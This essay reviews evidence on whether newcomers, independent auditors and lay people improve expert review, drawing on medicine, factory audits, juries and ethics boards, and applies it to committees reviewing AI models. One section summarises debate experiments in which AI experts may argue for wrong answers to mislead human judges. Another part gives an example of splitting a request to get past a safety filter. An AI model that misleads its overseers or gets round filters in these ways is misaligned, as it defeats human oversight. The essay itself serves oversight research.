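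A newcomer should therefore see the evidence before hearing what the team thinks of it. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomised trial on a medical simulator, found that fixation errors occur easily when someone has supplied a wrong diagnosis in advance. Participants who kept the wrong diagnosis had as much experience and knowledge as those who escaped it. The researchers pointed instead to the misleading start and to whether participants asked a few specific questions. The effect does not always appear. *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, a randomised trial from December 2025, found that doctors in a simulated anaesthetic emergency took about as long to reach the correct diagnosis however the handover was framed. Still, changing the order in which a reviewer reads the papers takes almost no effort.

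Woods and Cook list two other remedies for fixation: giving a team member the job of criticising the group's assessment, and providing better displays of what the plant is doing. A better display might have helped the Three Mile Island operators more than any visitor could have. The light on their panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and they took this to mean the valve had closed.

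### What a newcomer does not know

If newness were enough, patients would benefit when a new anaesthetist takes over during an operation. Hospitals make these changes when a shift ends or somebody needs a break, so doctors have been able to study them.

The early evidence was encouraging. Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues (1982) collected 1,089 reports of preventable errors and equipment failures in anaesthesia, and in 96 of them one anaesthetist had relieved another. In 28 of the 96 the relieving anaesthetist discovered a problem, and in 10 the change itself led to one. These numbers probably overstate the benefit of a newcomer, because an anaesthetist who finds a disconnected tube knows that she has caught something, while one who never hears about a patient's allergy may not learn that the handover was to blame for what happened next.

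Philip Jones and colleagues (2018) looked at outcomes instead of reports, using the records of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. For 5,941 of them, one anaesthetist handed over completely to another. Within 30 days, 44 per cent of these patients had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Long operations on very sick patients are more likely to outlast a shift, and when the researchers adjusted for differences like these, the gap shrank from 15 percentage points to 6.8, which still looked like serious harm from lost information.

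Melanie Meersch and colleagues (2022) then randomly assigned 1,817 patients at German hospitals either to keep the same anaesthetist or to change partway through. Bad outcomes, again death, readmission or a serious complication within 30 days, followed 30 per cent of the operations with a change and 33 per cent of those without. The result is compatible with anything from 6.8 percentage points fewer bad outcomes after a change to 1.9 points more. Random assignment makes this trial the better guide, and it all but rules out harm as large as Jones and colleagues estimated. It also gives no good evidence that a newcomer helps. In ordinary operations there may be few wrong diagnoses to correct, and whatever the newcomer notices has to make up for whatever the first anaesthetist forgot to mention.

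A review body can avoid most of this trade-off by adding a newcomer without removing anyone. The person who knows the history can still explain why the team dropped an earlier design. But it takes time to brief the newcomer and, as the accidents among newly formed airline crews suggest, for people to learn how to contradict each other.

### New to the factory or new to the job

People who are new to a case are often new to the work as well, which makes it hard to tell whether newness to the case or ignorance of the work explains what they notice. Factory inspections separate the two. Large brands hire firms of "social auditors" to check their suppliers for child labour, underpayment, blocked fire exits and similar breaches. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

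Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one company between 2004 and 2009. They compared each factory with itself over time and adjusted for the number of earlier audits, because factories fix some of the problems auditors report. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so the results are unlikely to reflect only which auditors went to which factories.

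Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 per cent fewer violations, an average of 6.2 instead of 6.5. The company ran courses on skills such as interpreting labour law and detecting manipulated payrolls, and each extra course the best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more reported violations. Reported violations also rose with the most senior member's length of service, though more slowly as the years went on. By the published coefficients, the rise would stop at about nine years. A graduate degree made no detectable difference.

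On these figures, using an auditor who is new to the factory adds about as many reported violations as two extra training courses. If a company replaced a returning auditor with a newcomer who had taken three fewer courses, the newcomer would, on average, report slightly fewer violations. The sample included no lay people without training or years of service, and nearly all the auditors had at least a bachelor's degree, so these figures are a poor basis for estimating how a lay inspector would do. But they suggest that the best newcomer is a well-trained auditor from another factory's team.

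In the factory audits, less experienced teams reported fewer breaches, which also counts against the idea that beginners notice more because nobody has taught them what to overlook. By contrast, earlier research on government inspectors, which Short and colleagues review, found that new inspectors tend to cite everything because they cannot yet judge which breaches are dangerous.

The main weakness of the study is that nobody inspected the factories a second time to check the auditors' findings. A longer list of violations could contain more false alarms, although each item was a yes-or-no matter, such as an unmarked aisle or inadequate first-aid supplies, so auditors had limited room to imagine violations. Short and colleagues also cannot tell whether returning auditors overlooked violations or saw them and let them pass. An auditor on her third visit may look mainly where she found problems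 last time. She may also let violations pass because she has come to like the manager.

Rotation deals with both possibilities, but few of the auditing managers Short and colleagues interviewed had worried about it. Several saw an advantage in sending the same people back, because an auditor who knows the building finishes sooner. A body that reviews successive versions of the same AI model will also be tempted to keep the same reviewers. It could keep most of its members and replace one or two at each review with people who already know how to read a safety evaluation.

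### Who pays

In the same audits, auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid (5.9 instead of 6.5). This difference is about twice the effect of a returning auditor. In *Monitoring the Monitors*, a shorter account of the research, Short, Toffel and Hugill say this supports the argument that organisations should not pay their own auditors.

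Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed rate from a central fund and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements to check them. Under the old arrangement, auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the real emissions were higher. Under the new one, they were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the plants then cut their pollution.

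The researchers changed the payment, the assignment and the checking together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But it does show that specialists may see a problem and fail to report it because of who employs them. A lay person or a new expert would not have solved that if the plant were still paying them. An AI developer that selects and pays the evaluators of its own model has much the same arrangement as the Gujarat plants had at the start. A review body that relies on those evaluations should at least repeat a few of them with people it has chosen itself.

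An independent checker has less access to information, because nobody in the organisation is obliged to tell her anything. The US Air Force found that distant software checkers reported late, partly for this reason.

### Lack of knowledge

The argument for choosing someone ignorant of the field is that specialists see only what they are trained to see. Its supporters often cite an experiment by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013), who asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye-tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked straight at it.

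People who tell this story often leave out the control group. Drew and colleagues gave the same search to 25 people without medical training, who found only 12 per cent of the nodules, compared with 55 per cent for the radiologists. None of the 25 saw the gorilla, whereas four radiologists did. That difference could be luck, but it gives no support to the idea that lay people would have spotted the gorilla.

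The lay people had the same task as the radiologists, and that task may have blinded both groups. A later study by Lauren Williams and colleagues (2021) supports this explanation. They asked 50 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and 66 per cent missed a large breast tumour that was also visible in the final scan. When the researchers asked another 30 radiologists to look for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3 per cent missed it. Experience did not predict which radiologists missed the tumour. Changing the instruction helped where using lay people had not, and it is far cheaper than bringing in outsiders. A review body can do something similar by asking one expert member to ignore the question on the agenda and report anything odd in the documents.

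A list of questions cannot simply give lay people an expert's ability to spot errors, either. *Development and validation of a checklist* reports how often reviewers of radiotherapy plans noticed a mismatch between the prescribed dose and the coverage of the region under treatment. Without a checklist, half of the physicists and none of the residents, who were still in training, noticed it. With one, all of the physicists and 17 per cent of the residents did. The checklist probably helped the residents less because a reviewer who knows what to ask still has to recognise a wrong answer. The two groups took part in separate studies, and this is only one type of error, but the researchers also attributed the difference to clinical experience.

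Lay judgement does better when the subject is closer to ordinary life. Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers (2020) gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology plain descriptions of 27 published social science findings and asked them to predict which had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. Participants were right 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 67 per cent when the researchers also told participants how strong the original evidence was.

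This is a real but small signal from people with no training, and an expert group whose members had all believed a weak finding might have gained from hearing it. A lay reviewer with 59 per cent accuracy would still be wrong about four plans in every ten. Researchers who bet on the outcomes of the two replication projects that supplied these studies did better, with final prices pointing the right way for roughly three-quarters of the results in one project and 86 per cent in the other. The comparison is rough, because the sets of studies differ and a market pools many people's opinions. The subject matter also helped the lay participants. Most people have spent a lifetime watching how others behave and can tell when a claim about behaviour sounds unlikely, but few have comparable experience of technical subjects such as rocket seals.

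An AI review body faces some questions that need specialists, such as whether a test of a model's abilities measures what its designers intended. On other questions, such as whether teenagers will try to get around an age check, a lay person, particularly a parent or teacher, may judge as well as an engineer.

### Social distance

A newcomer who has the same information as a group can still change what the group does. Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale (2009) tested this with members of American fraternities and sororities, student societies whose members tend to be loyal to their own house. Students first studied a murder mystery alone and chose a suspect. Three members of one house then started discussing the case, and five minutes later a fourth student from either the same house or a different one joined them.

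Groups with a newcomer from another house named the right suspect 60 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for groups with a newcomer from their own house. Yet members of the more successful groups felt less confident about their answer and thought the discussion had gone less well.

The newcomers' ideas were no better. The gain came from the existing members, especially any who found themselves agreeing with the newcomer against their own friends. This was uncomfortable, and it seems to have made them work harder to explain why opinions differed. In terms of the three claims about lay people, the outsiders helped by changing how the others behaved, not by spotting the answer.

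That large effect comes from one experiment with students on a puzzle with a known solution, and there seems to have been no direct replication. Studies of racially mixed juries point in a similar direction, but work teams do not show a general benefit from diversity. Suzanne Bell and colleagues (2011) combined many studies of work teams and found that teams with more varied professional backgrounds performed slightly better, while teams more varied in race and sex performed slightly worse. Social distance may help a group settle a disagreement carefully but do little for its other work.

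Social distance can prevent a group from learning what a newcomer knows. Floor Rink and colleagues (2013) reviewed five decades of research on newcomers and found that a team may rethink its methods when someone joins but still not use the newcomer's knowledge or accept the newcomer as a member. The three seldom happen together. An experiment by Aimee Kane, Linda Argote and John Levine (2005) shows one reason. They had small groups fold paper boats on a production line, then moved in a member from another group who had learned a different method. Groups were more likely to adopt a better method if the newcomer shared an identity with them.

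The right amount of social distance depends on whether the group already has the knowledge it needs. If it does but its members agree too easily, a stranger may make them argue properly. If newcomers are there to supply knowledge the others lack, as the tsunami expert Okamura was, distance is a disadvantage. They need the same papers as the other members, full membership and perhaps a colleague who introduces them as part of the group.

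An outsider may also need to be socially close to people outside the expert group. In the factory audits, all-female teams reported 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7 per cent more. Auditors told Short and colleagues that most factory workers were women, who talked more openly to female auditors. Earlier research also suggests that women apply rules more strictly, so openness may be only part of the explanation. For a review body, the equivalent of the factory workers might be the junior engineers who ran the tests, who may tell a reviewer who used to do their job things they would not tell a distinguished professor.

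### What each kind of distance buys and costs

| Kind of distance | What it buys | What it costs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fresh eyes:** new to the case | Breaks fixation; in factory audits, 6.5 reported violations instead of 6.2 | Briefing time, and lost information if the newcomer replaces somebody | Consistent for trained newcomers in emergencies; no clear gain from routine changes of anaesthetist |
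| **Independence:** no stake and no dependence on those who have one | Honest reporting of what the reviewer sees; 6.5 reported violations instead of 5.9, and far fewer false passes in Gujarat | Slower and poorer access to information | The best of the four, with one randomised field experiment that checked the truth, though it changed several things together |
| **Lack of knowledge:** a lay person | A little better than guessing about everyday human behaviour | Misses most technical flaws, and gains less from a checklist | Against lay people as spotters of technical flaws; these studies did not test what their questions prompt experts to find |
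| **Social distance:** outside the group's circle | More careful discussion of what members already know | Discomfort, lower confidence, and a risk that the group ignores what the newcomer knows | One striking experiment with students; mixed results in work teams |

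## Questioning experts: what lay people ask and what it reveals

Lay people rarely spot technical flaws on their own, but their questions might still lead an expert to one. Juries provide the best record of lay people questioning experts. Jurors listen to doctors, engineers and accountants, often on opposite sides, and some American courts let jurors put written questions to them. The jurors then decide whom to believe with no specialist in the room, unlike lay judges in some countries, who sit beside professional ones.

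### What jurors ask

Arizona requires its courts to let jurors submit questions for witnesses in civil trials. Its Supreme Court also let researchers film 50 of these trials in Tucson, including the jury's deliberations, which are normally secret. *Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) analysed all 829 questions from the jurors. Jurors submitted unsigned written questions, and the judge discussed each one with the lawyers, out of the jury's hearing, before deciding whether to read it to the witness. Judges let witnesses answer 76 per cent of the questions.

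The procedure added 34 minutes to the average trial, or about a minute and a half per hour, and the judge and lawyers spent almost half of that time discussing which questions to allow. It can add much more time in a notorious case. In *Jurors Asking Questions* (Herndon and Smith, 2016), a debate between two federal judges, Smith notes that jurors at the murder trial of Jodi Arias asked her more than 150 questions, which added three days.

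About 28 per cent of the Tucson questions asked for background, such as a date or the meaning of a term. Another 17 per cent asked about a witness's motives or character. In the largest group, 42 per cent, jurors compared a witness's claim with something else that ought to agree with it, which Diamond and colleagues call cross-checking. "What test, or determination, besides subjective patient's 'say so' determined migraine?" one juror asked. In another case, after an engineer testified about the effects of a collision, a juror wrote, "Not knowing how he was sitting, or his weight ..." Another juror asked an expert to compare the accident with backing into a light pole in a car park.

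These jurors did not need to know medicine or engineering. The question about the shoulder raised two things missing from the engineer's reasoning, and anyone who has sat in a car knows that they matter. More than half of the 50 trials were about road accidents, so jurors could often draw on their own experience. They would have had less relevant experience in a case about a chemical plant.

Jurors in Tucson asked expert witnesses 257 questions, and only 15 were about the expert's credentials or experience, although critics of juries worry that lay people defer to impressive titles. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, adds that a third of the questions were about causation. The jurors were clearly thinking about the testimony, though they may not have understood it. They asked no questions of just over half of the experts, and silence can mean that a juror is satisfied or confused.

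Critics also fear that jurors who ask questions will start to argue for one side. Diamond and colleagues classed 69 of the questions (8 per cent) as argumentative, meaning that the juror seemed to be proving a point instead of seeking information. Ten of the 69 came from one trial, and the same juror probably wrote eight of those ten.

A bigger problem is getting people to ask anything. In a pilot project in federal courts in the American Midwest, three judges told jurors at the start of seven trials that they could ask questions, and never mentioned it again. Nobody asked a question, and afterwards only 38 per cent of the jurors knew that they could have. Ten other judges invited questions after every witness and got some. An eleventh did so only after the first witness, and got questions only for that witness. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors* describes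 a survey of jurors at six English criminal courts, in which two-thirds had wanted to ask something but only half of those had felt able to. Some thought it was not their place to ask.

Courts also refuse some questions that a review body should welcome. Jurors in road accident cases wanted to know which driver the police had fined, because a police officer has no stake in the claim. The rules of evidence generally exclude the answer, partly because jurors are supposed to judge for themselves. A body reviewing a technical plan has no such rule and can ask what independent people have already concluded.

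### Whether the answers improve the decision

Nobody has shown that these questions made verdicts more accurate. The Arizona films cannot show whether they did, because every jury in that study could ask questions. In *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials* (1988), Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod randomly chose which real juries could ask questions in 67 Wisconsin trials. They found that questions eased jurors' doubts about the testimony but did not uncover important issues.

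In Heuer and Penrod's second experiment, which covered 160 trials in 33 states, jurors who could ask questions rated themselves better informed than those who could not. In *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking* (1996), they concluded from both experiments that questions helped jurors understand the case and did no harm, but did not help to get at the truth or alert the lawyers to points that needed more work. The researchers relied heavily on questionnaires, so these findings partly reflect what jurors, lawyers and judges thought had happened. The jurors' ratings of themselves are also weak evidence that they were better informed.

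Jurors did use information from individual answers. In one Tucson trial, a patient blamed a doctor's treatment for partial paralysis, and a juror asked how soon paralysis appears after nerve damage. The defence's expert replied that it appears immediately. The jurors discussed this three times, concluded that the timing did not fit and found for the doctor. If the expert was right, the question may have prevented an unjust verdict against the doctor, but if he was wrong, it helped the jurors reach a verdict based on his mistake. No one knows whether a lawyer would otherwise have asked the same question a few minutes later.

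Bornstein and Greene (2011) point out in *Jury Decision Making* that in most trials it is impossible to know which verdict was right. Researchers therefore often ask the judge what he or she would have decided. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel did this for *The American Jury* (1966) and found that judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of cases. Valerie Hans reports that later studies also found substantial agreement, and that disagreement was no more common in complex trials. These findings are reassuring about lay people who have heard the evidence from both sides, but they do not show how useful lay people's questions are. Judges may also know no more science than jurors do.

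A mock trial comes closer to a test, because its designers know which statements about the science are correct. *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (National Institute of Justice, 2005) describes an experiment in which 480 people called for jury service in Delaware watched a filmed robbery trial. The main evidence was two hairs in the hood of a sweatshirt that matched the defendant's mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers and share with all their maternal relatives. The prosecution's expert estimated that 6 men in the area could have left the hairs, and the defence's expert said 57.

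Some of the 60 juries could send questions to a DNA expert. Only 22 per cent of the jurors in those juries did so, and they understood the evidence no better than the others. Jurors who used a checklist or a notebook containing the experts' slides understood more. A quarter of all the jurors thought that someone had probably contaminated the samples, although neither side had suggested it. On the evidence available, a reviewer who raised that worry would have raised a false alarm, though a laboratory could have checked for contamination.

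The test of questioning was small. Ten juries could ask questions and take notes, and another ten could do both and also had the checklist and notebook, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of asking questions. But the Scottish Government found no other mock-jury study that measured whether asking questions improves understanding.

Even simple questions may come more readily to people with experience. Sieck, Peluso and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Questioning Strategies for Making Sense of a Surprise*, gave 60 people a true story from Kosovo. The US military had reduced the armed escort on buses that took Serb students to college, and had run a campaign to persuade the students that the buses were still safe. Most of the students stopped riding anyway. Some participants were lay people, some were trained in this kind of persuasion, and some had also practised it in the field.

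The useful questions were why the students had stopped and whether somebody else was deciding for them. Of those with field experience, 23 per cent asked each question, compared with 10 and 5 per cent of lay people and 4 and 9 per cent of those with training alone. The students' mothers were deciding, but only three of the 60 guessed this, so the experienced participants were not just asking about something they already knew. The numbers are small, but they count against the idea that ignorance makes people ask basic questions, and experience may teach people which of their assumptions tend to fail.

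### What discussion corrects and what it leaves wrong

Jurors also question each other, and mock-jury studies show which mistakes this corrects. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed 69 juries a re-enacted murder trial. The average juror remembered about 60 per cent of the facts, but a jury's members together remembered more than 90 per cent. For the judge's instructions on the law, the figures were under 30 per cent and about 80 per cent. At least one juror therefore usually remembered the answer, but the others still had to recognise that it was right.

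Ellsworth (1989), in *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?*, showed nearly the same film to 18 juries in California and recorded an hour of each jury's deliberation. The defendant said that the victim had come at him with a razor and run onto his knife, but the coroner had found the razor folded in the dead man's back pocket. Jurors suggested that the victim had put it away after being stabbed, or that a policeman or passer-by had put it there. Most juries dropped the subject, came back to it later and decided that these explanations were far-fetched. After an hour, no jury still held a mistaken view of an important fact. On a test of the facts, jurors averaged 8.8 out of 14, where guessing would give 3.5. They did better than people who had watched the film without discussing it.

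The jurors' discussion of the law went much worse. They spent a fifth of their time on it, but on a true-or-false test of the judge's instructions they did no better than people who had not deliberated, and Ellsworth could not distinguish their scores from guessing. When a jury changed its mind on a point of law, it corrected an error 52 per cent of the time and introduced one 48 per cent of the time.

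Jurors could probably test the story about the razor against common sense, but they had nothing against which to check another juror's confident definition of second-degree murder. Ellsworth did not let them take notes, and they heard the judge's instructions only on film. They were also poor at recognising expertise in each other. Most juries chose as foreman a man who claimed experience or who sat at the head of the table, but the foremen were hardly more likely than the other jurors to have served on a jury before.

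Lay people can correct mistakes about science when they have access to the right answer. In the DNA experiment, discussion raised the jurors' scores, and Hans reports that the least educated gained most. Diamond found in the Tucson films that jurors who had mastered an expert's evidence explained it to the rest and tended to have the most influence. A review body can copy the conditions that helped by giving every member its standard in writing and keeping the expert available while members discuss the plan. It should also delay voting, since Ellsworth's juries that postponed their first vote discussed more of the facts, and Hastie and his colleagues had found that people who vote early then defend their vote.

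Who is in the group matters too. Samuel Sommers (2006) had 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan consider the case of a black man accused of sexual assault. Some juries were all white, and others had four white members and two black. The mixed juries talked for about 50 minutes instead of 38 and covered more of the facts, but they made fewer factual errors, about four per jury instead of seven, and left fewer of them uncorrected. As in the experiment in which a stranger joined a group of friends to solve a murder mystery, much of the gain came from the majority, since white jurors made fewer mistakes when they sat with black jurors. But the study used only 29 juries and one case, and race was directly relevant to the trial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a technical committee.

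### How a question helps when the asker does not know the answer

Jury studies measure what listeners learn. A lay person's question might also help the expert who answers it, and psychologists have found several reasons why it could.

People overestimate how well they understand things until they have to explain them. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The ratings fell after participants wrote step-by-step accounts of how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures, such as baking biscuits. People can easily tell whether they can name a capital, but they can mistake a vague picture of a lock for an explanation of how it works.

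Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil (2016) found that graduates overrated their ability to explain topics from the subject they had studied, apparently because they did not notice how much detail they had forgotten. An engineer who last worked through a calculation eight years ago may similarly overrate their ability to explain it. If the engineer answers a question with a technical term, a lay person is probably more likely than a colleague to ask what it means.

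People who notice a gap in their understanding do not always change their opinion. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) reported that people's views on a policy became less extreme after they had to explain how it would work. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiments with about a thousand people, who again admitted to understanding less than they had thought, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before. An expert who struggles to explain a plan may therefore still recommend it, so the committee should write down what the expert could not explain.

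The kind of question also affects how hard the expert has to think. Rod Roscoe and Michelene Chi (2007) reviewed research on students who tutor each other. They found that tutors learn from teaching, but usually less than one might hope, because they mostly repeat what they know. Tutors learn more when they have to check their own understanding or connect ideas, which a pupil's question can prompt them to do. Questions about why something happens, or what would happen if one part changed, are harder to answer from memory than requests for a definition.

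Experts may think differently just because they expect questions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability, in which people know that they will have to justify a judgement. They concluded that accountability produces careful, self-critical thinking only under certain conditions. People must learn about it before they make up their minds, because afterwards they tend to look for arguments for what they have already decided. They must not know what the audience thinks, or they will simply agree with it. The audience must also care about accuracy, be interested in how people reached the judgement, have a legitimate reason to ask and be reasonably well informed.

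A newcomer whose opinions nobody knows meets most of the conditions on this list, but a completely naive one does not meet the last. The case of the US Air Force's software developers, who worked more carefully when they expected a capable team to check their work, fits the whole list better. The emphasis on process has also needed correcting. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters who answered for the accuracy of their predictions did better than those who answered only for their methods, though the second group shared knowledge more effectively. A committee should therefore ask experts how they reached a conclusion and also record whether it turned out to be true.

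Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Nobody seems to have tested the most important step here, whether specialists find more flaws in a real plan by explaining it to a lay person than by explaining it to each other.

### Questioning one expert or hearing two

Questions work badly if the expert wants to mislead, because a witness with a false but consistent story can answer every question a lay person thinks of. In one asbestos trial that Hans describes, the plaintiffs' expert testified that asbestosis, a lung disease, grows steadily worse. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies, so the jury awarded damages as though every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest of them.

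AI researchers have studied this problem experimentally, because people increasingly have to judge work by systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with people as the experts. Judges answered questions about long stories that they could not read. The experts, who were experienced debaters, could read the story and show the judge short quotations from it. In some sessions, two experts defended opposite answers. In others, which the researchers call consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert who had an even chance of defending the wrong answer. Judges chose correctly 84 per cent of the time with two experts and 74 per cent with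 one, and the debates were also shorter. When the language model GPT-4 played the experts, the two arrangements worked about equally well. The researchers thought the model was not yet skilled enough at misleading people for an opponent to make much difference.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) then found a clear difference when the experts were AI models. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time when two models argued opposite sides, 78 per cent with one model and 60 per cent with no help. Training the models to be more persuasive made the judges of debates more accurate, which suggests that persuasion favours the true answer when both sides can use it.

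Other versions worked less well. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave readers written arguments for opposite answers to similar questions, and neither a single exchange nor an added round of rebuttal helped. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, used weaker AI models as the judges. Two experts beat one on every type of task when the single expert had to defend an assigned answer. But debate had a clear advantage over no help mainly when the experts could read a text the judge could not see. Results were mixed on mathematics and other problems where the judge lacked skill rather than documents.

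Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) moved the experiment to factual claims about Covid-19, on which many people already had firm views. Hearing two opposed AI advisers made human judges about 10 per cent more accurate than hearing one. The gain was about 15 per cent for people with mainstream beliefs and 5 per cent for sceptics, so the method helps less when a judge has more false beliefs to correct. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the gap in ability between expert and judge widens, by having weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in several games. With a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength, the weaker side succeeded in about half of the debate games, and less often as the gap widened. Today's models are much stronger than those in all these experiments, so their human judges are probably at a greater disadvantage than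 the judges in 2023 were.

Whether opposing experts help a lay judge depends mainly on whether the judge can check what they say. In the story experiments, both experts worked from the same text, and the judge could trust that the quotations were genuine. Opposing experts in court often appeal to experience that jurors do not share. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008), whose work Hans reviews, found that an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of all expert testimony, including testimony based on good research, without helping them tell good research from bad. A committee that invites two experts should have both argue from the same test results and let members see every passage either one quotes.

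### Question forms worth using

Suppose an AI developer tells a review body that its model is safe to release because its safety filter blocks 99 per cent (an invented figure) of requests for help making dangerous chemicals. If a lay member asked, "Are you sure?", the developer would say yes.

The jurors' habit of asking about the measurement is more useful. Asking "What did you count, and who wrote the requests?" might reveal that the team tested 200 requests and that two got through. With a sample that small, the true failure rate could still be about 3.5 per cent. The answer might also reveal that the people who built the filter wrote the requests, so the test contains only tricks they had already thought of. The lay member does not need to know how to calculate the margin of error, because a specialist on the committee can do it once the team has given its numbers.

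An impressive-sounding percentage is easier to judge with a comparison. To answer "How many would get through in a month?", the developer has to turn the rate into a count. If users send 50,000 such requests a month, 500 get through at 1 per cent and 1,750 at 3.5 per cent. The same percentage could look better or worse after the developer answers "What was the figure for the last model?" or "How often does a determined person succeed with a search engine?"

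To find out whether the developer understands the filter, a member can say, "Take one request and tell us what happens to it, step by step, until the user sees an answer." In experiments on explanatory depth, people became less confident in their understanding after attempting this kind of explanation. This request is better than "Why do you think the filter is good?", which invites a list of arguments in its favour. While answering, the developer may find that nobody knows what the filter does with a request spread over several messages. The member should then ask what would happen if the user split the request in three, since a question about a changed condition is harder to answer from memory.

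The asbestos jury needed somebody to ask, "Is that true of every patient?" The equivalent question about a filter that blocks 99 per cent of the requests it should is "For which users or kinds of request is the figure lower?" Such a filter could block all of those requests in English but only a third of them in Welsh.

The strongest evidence from the jury experiments favours a series of small questions in writing. The checklist in the DNA trial began by asking whether the robber had probably worn the sweatshirt, and told jurors that if he had not, the hair analysis could not help them. It went on to whether the laboratory had read the DNA correctly, whether the samples matched, how common the match was and how many local men it left. For the filter, the list might run:

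1. Do the test requests resemble what real users would send? If not, the 99 per cent does not help the committee.
2. Did somebody check correctly which answers were dangerous? If not, the figure is unreliable.
3. Did the team test the version that it intends to release? If not, the figure describes a different product.
4. How many dangerous answers would get through in a month, on the developer's estimate and on the most pessimistic estimate that fits the test?
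5. Is that number acceptable under the standard that the committee wrote down beforehand?

A lay member can ask every question on the list, but judging the answers to the first three takes some technical knowledge. The committee should therefore also put those three to a second expert, preferably one whom the developer does not pay and who has been asked to argue that the filter is not good enough. Both experts should work from the full set of 200 requests and answers, and members should be able to read the two requests that got through the filter.

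## Seating lay members on an expert committee

Organisations that want lay questions about a technical plan usually give one or two lay people seats on a committee of specialists. Unlike jurors, who decide alone, these members must ask their questions in front of colleagues who know far more than they do and can outvote them.

Committees that review American medical research have included lay members for decades. Researchers normally need approval from one of these committees, called an institutional review board, before they begin a federally funded or regulated study on people. The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it.

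### The rule and the reason for it

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires each institutional review board to have at least five members. At least one must have mainly non-scientific concerns, and at least one must have no other connection with the institution, even through close family. Although the first requirement calls for a lay person and the second for an independent one, an office of the National Institutes of Health decided that one individual could meet both. Klitzman, in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, doubts that this fits the intent of the rule.

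In 2011, SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, wrote in its *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist* that an institutional review board needs at least one member who does not identify with the researchers. Klitzman adds that such members presumably share the concerns of potential participants, and that people from outside the institution have fewer conflicts of interest. None of these reasons depends on lay people finding technical errors.

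Federal agencies disagree about who counts as a non-scientist. The Food and Drug Administration wants someone with little or no scientific or medical training, which rules out nurses and pharmacists. The health department's research protection office asks whether a person's background would lead them to look at research from outside the scientific disciplines. Meeting either definition doesn't guarantee that a member will have different priorities. Relias Media's *Nurses can add ethical focus to IRB deliberations* describes a survey of board members by the sociologist William Rothstein, in which unaffiliated members answered much like administrators and pharmacists. Nurses attached more importance than average to consent and confidentiality, but their colleagues rated them among the least influential members.

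Independence is hard to define too. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining the board of Ochsner, a Louisiana health system, as a community member after more than 50 years as a research scientist. He had served on review boards for 25 of those years and had worked at Ochsner for a time after Hurricane Katrina. The head of the board was also his doctor. He may well have been an excellent reviewer, but he was not a lay person, and a stranger would have been more independent.

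The rule gives the lay member little power. A meeting is valid only if a majority of members attend, including a non-scientist, and approval takes a majority of those present. On the smallest legal board, three of the five members can meet, and two scientists can approve a study over the non-scientist's objection. *Quorum* (2025), a set of training slides from the University of California, San Diego, explains that the unaffiliated member has to be on the roster but doesn't have to attend, although one generally does at that university.

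### What lay members do in meetings

For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues recorded 17 meetings at large medical research centres and interviewed 15 unaffiliated members and 152 other members and staff. Boards usually assign each study to a primary reviewer and one or two others, who read it closely and lead the discussion. The unaffiliated members were seldom primary reviewers and were hesitant about the job. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those positions. They played a markedly greater role when they were not assigned to a study.

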